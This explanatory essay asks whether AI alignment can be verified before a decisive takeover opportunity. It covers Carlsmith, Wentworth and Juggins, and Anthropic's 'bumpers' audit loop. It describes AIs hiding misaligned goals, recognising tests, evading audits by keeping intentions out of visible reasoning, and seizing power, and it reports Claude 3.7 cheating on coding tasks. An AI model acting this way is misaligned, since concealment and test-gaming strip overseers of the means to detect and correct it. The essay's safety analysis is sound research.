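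Agents that never communicate may still seek power at the same time. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in. People may recover from one attempt before the next begins if the two come six months apart, but may not if they come a few days apart. Agents trained in the same way may also share a flaw, which makes them more likely to fail together, as it does with backup systems.

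There may also be no clear moment when an advantage begins. An AI's chance of a successful takeover could rise from one model to the next, so people might not know that a critical try was under way.

### Whether the safe setting is similar enough

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, that behaviour may change between the two settings. Nearly everyone accepts that a change is possible, but people disagree about how likely a catastrophic one is and whether safe tests can make it unlikely.

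Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), names the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A *dangerous input* is any situation that offers the AI a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, then rely on it to refuse the opportunity when a dangerous one arrives. This need not be difficult in itself. Most people are confident that a close friend would not kill them given the chance, although the friend has never had a safe chance to prove it. Carlsmith lists five things that make it harder with AI:

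- Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI behaved well, even in a safe test.
- They may recognise bad behaviour but fail to train it away.
- They can't create some of the conditions they want to test, such as a world in which someone has just cured cancer.
- The AI may actively work against their tests.
- They can't yet read its internal processes well enough to predict its choices.

The number of safe tests also shrinks as AI becomes more capable. A model that can't write a working attack on a computer is safe to test on an ordinary network, but a model with superhuman hacking skills might not be.

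The best reason to expect a difference is that real power changes what an AI could gain by misbehaving. A model with a goal its developers would reject has little to gain from acting on it while they can still correct the model. A long record of good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI would seize power if it could. If such an AI would misbehave in one safe test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests reduce the probability to about 1.2%. But if it would behave well until it had a real opportunity, it would pass all 3,000 tests just as a safe AI would, and the probability stays at 20%.

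Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because a model that recognises tests can behave well in them even when they imitate a real opportunity. A model can also behave well without recognising the test if it correctly estimates that an attempt would fail.

However, an AI that still makes mistakes at everything else seems unlikely to conceal its aims so perfectly. If its ability rises gradually, it will probably pass through a period in which it sometimes misjudges its chances or reveals its aims. It might even have a reason to act early, with only a 10% chance of success, if its developers were about to replace it with a model that had different goals. Developers would then see failures of growing severity before any irrecoverable one. The misbehaviour of 2026 at least shows that some AIs are poor at concealment.

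They would still have to respond well to what they saw, or they could miss every opportunity to solve the problem, however many they had. A developer under commercial pressure might train a model until a fault became rare enough to tolerate, then build a more capable one. If the training had removed only the visible cases, the fault would return in a form that was harder to detect.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), gives another reason for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current training gives AIs strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would destroy nearly everything people value. Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that relentlessly pursues long-term goals, but he thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He expects this to leave more room for error, because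 such an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Image-recognition software makes strange mistakes on pictures altered to fool it, yet works well enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those in its training data.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an image classifier has nothing to gain from an error. Carlsmith says that his argument gives no extra reassurance about AIs that pretend to be aligned. His stronger argument is that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence of danger should also count its good behaviour there as evidence of safety. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, though he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on them would fail. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay and said that he spoke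 only for himself.

Neither side can settle the matter by running more safe tests of the same kind, but researchers can test how well their predictions carry over to new settings. They can forecast how a new model will behave when it gains an ability that older ones lacked, then check the forecast where a mistake is harmless. A run of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that they understand how behaviour changes with ability. It would be weaker evidence about how behaviour changes when a model gains real power, which is the change that matters most, because none of the tested models would have had such power.

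### Whether small steps are safer

One hope is to cross the gap in small steps. Developers would first align an AI that can do research about as well as a person. That AI would help them check a slightly more capable one, which would help check the next. No system would have to judge another far beyond its own ability, and the amount of checking could grow with the work to be checked.

Errors could still accumulate along the chain, since every step must work. Smaller steps mean more of them, so they help only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Suppose one large jump carries a 20% risk. Ten equal steps with a 2% risk each would carry a total risk of about 18%, which is only slightly lower. If risk is instead proportional to the square of a step's size, each step carries a 0.2% risk and the total is about 2%. The second case is plausible if large jumps introduce many unfamiliar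 behaviours at once and small ones introduce few. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI.

A single small step can also matter more than all the others. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines a developer who aligns an AI that is almost, but not quite, powerful enough to kill everyone. That success may give the developer false confidence about the next AI, just as a working steam engine might give false confidence to someone about to drive the first motor vehicle without having heard of brakes. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI refuses a real opportunity to take control, its refusal is meaningful evidence that the method works, and that such an AI could help with later steps. But this evidence and help would come *after* the first dangerous step, and each later step is also a critical try.

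*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects more broadly to plans that leave the hard part for AIs to solve. It compares them to a NASA that can build rockets only out of wood, has no idea what material would survive the burning fuel, and counts the change from maple to oak as progress. The comparison is fair if present methods are of the wrong kind, but less so if they already work in part, and researchers disagree about which is true. The best defence the paper considers is that refusing the gamble would not help if a competitor took it instead. If true, that would be a reason to prefer one gamble to another, but it would not make either safe.

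### When trial and error fails

In the post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if people can see the problems with AI and try again, they will probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process fails. It can fail because an AI's ability jumps suddenly, because the AI hides its faults, or because people do not recognise a fault when they see it.

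Wentworth's argument assumes that people generally act on problems they can see. This is not guaranteed, since CrowdStrike's outage came 17 years after Symantec crashed its customers' computers in a similar way. But he is right that a method that works only when faults are visible and harmless does not help in the most dangerous cases.

Juggins, in *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026), agrees with Wentworth about the danger but objects to treating these futures as fixed facts, because people can change how much room there is for trial and error. He also argues that the missing evidence is a problem for every technical plan, including those that rely on theory, since theorists reasoning about superintelligence still draw on observations of a world that has never contained it. Experiments on present AIs, mathematical models and tools for reading an AI's internal processes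 can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

Juggins divides the remedies into two groups. Some make it more likely that lessons from one model will apply to the next. Researchers could build theories that predict the effect of a new ability, check them against past models and accumulate a record of good predictions. They could also continuously measure the effects of AI once people use it. Other remedies reduce how far the lessons must generalize. Developers could build models only slightly more capable than the last, and train a new one only after showing that the current one is adequately aligned and explaining why. Weaker, trusted AIs could help contain failures, and society could strengthen its cybersecurity, its defences against pandemics and the backups for its essential services. He thinks developers should proceed as slowly as they can.

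The plan assumes that an early failure with a superhuman AI would be small and visible enough to survive. It also assumes that competition between developers would ease a great deal, and Juggins leaves it to others to work out how to achieve that. One reader replied that governance would probably not change enough to allow such a sensible plan. The reader suggested exposing AIs to simulations of future situations while people can still control the AIs. Juggins thought this valuable but worried that models are becoming good at recognising simulations.

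He also thinks failure is more likely to come from people gradually handing infrastructure and information flows to many capable systems, with no clear point of no return, than from a sudden takeover by one AI. In that case, a developer waiting for one identifiable critical try could miss it.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to rely on detecting and correcting misalignment, without first understanding alignment well enough to guarantee it. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The proposal covers early AIs that match human experts in at least some important fields, and works as a loop:

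1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. They audit it several times during training with many different methods, such as examining its internal processes and trying to provoke misbehaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again with a change meant to remove the cause.
4. If a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to the third step.

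If the loop keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks so hard.

The proposal rests on the hypotheses that the warning signs will stop after a reasonably small number of attempts and that a model which no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned. Both depend on the assumption that some known technique can detect any misalignment serious enough to cause irrecoverable harm before the harm occurs. Anthropic also assumes that existing training methods can align such models under good conditions, and that a reliable theory of alignment will not arrive soon. As a small example of the loop, it cites its model Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions showed signs of cheating on programming tasks, and changes to training partly corrected this.

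Anthropic expects half a dozen well-built bumpers to be enough at this level of ability. If each of six independent audits catches 80% of misaligned models, only about one in 15,600 will get past all six. But far more could get past if the audits share a weakness, such as being easy to recognise as tests.

Repeating the loop creates another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges. Developers reject the models that fail the audits, so a misaligned model survives only if it can pass them. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and developers keep trying until a model does, the chance that the survivor is misaligned is

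(1 − a)m / [a + (1 − a)m].

With *m* at 1%, the result depends heavily on how often training succeeds.

| Chance that an attempt is aligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

A long series of failed attempts is therefore a warning in itself, even if the last model passes every audit. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but in practice developers could learn from each failure and raise *a*, or accidentally teach the model to hide its faults and raise *m*. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent bumpers might run the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening them, whereas with only two or three bumpers a handful of attempts could be too many. The estimate of thousands looks optimistic. If a model passes only once in 1,000 attempts on average, a developer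 who wants to be 99% sure that a model that passes is aligned needs audits that miss no more than about one misaligned model in 100,000.

Anthropic proposes testing the bumpers by having researchers who know all of them deliberately build a misaligned model that tries to get past them. This could reveal a weakness, but if the researchers fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many kinds of misaligned model they did not build.

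Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies most directly to the assumption about detection, since developers would have checked the audits only on AIs that lacked real power. Anthropic responds by limiting the proposal to AIs that are not substantially superhuman. To avoid detection, such an AI would have to keep any sign of its intentions out of its written reasoning and the internal processes that people can read, while telling real opportunities apart from many artificial ones. Beyond that level, Anthropic expects both of its hypotheses to become less reliable, and hopes that trustworthy AI researchers will have found better methods by then.

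The proposal is sensible for models whose failures people can survive. Monitoring after release is useful only if someone can still withdraw the model after its first serious failure. Bumpers can make an early AI more trustworthy and help with later ones, but using them does not rehearse the point at which withdrawal becomes impossible.

### The choices left

If nobody can rehearse the dangerous step, one option is not to take it. Juggins calls this the only truly safe plan for superintelligence. Not taking the step gives up or postpones its benefits, and works only if everyone else able to take it also refrains. Yudkowsky expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An agreement would therefore have to cover many organisations and last a long time. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a draft treaty. An agreement could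 still permit AIs that people have good reason to think are too weak to cause an irrecoverable failure, though someone would have to decide where that limit lies.

Developers can also make each step smaller by increasing ability slowly and checking each model thoroughly before building the next. This gives people more chances to see a fault while they can still correct it. But it helps only if the risk of each step falls faster than the step's size, and if developers are willing to stop after a bad result.

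The last is to ensure that no single failure is irrecoverable. This challenges the second premise and does not require anyone to know how an AI would behave with power. People could limit what each AI controls and keep essential services able to run without it. They would also have to prepare for several AIs failing together, because a backup trained in the same way may have the same fault.

Such an arrangement makes AI less convenient, and it can still fail if an AI is more capable than people believed. But people can rehearse much of the recovery. A hospital can switch off its AI systems for a day to see whether staff can still treat patients, and an electricity company can practise restarting its network by hand. These drills would not show whether an AI could prevent people from switching it off. People would have to test that separately, while failure was still harmless.
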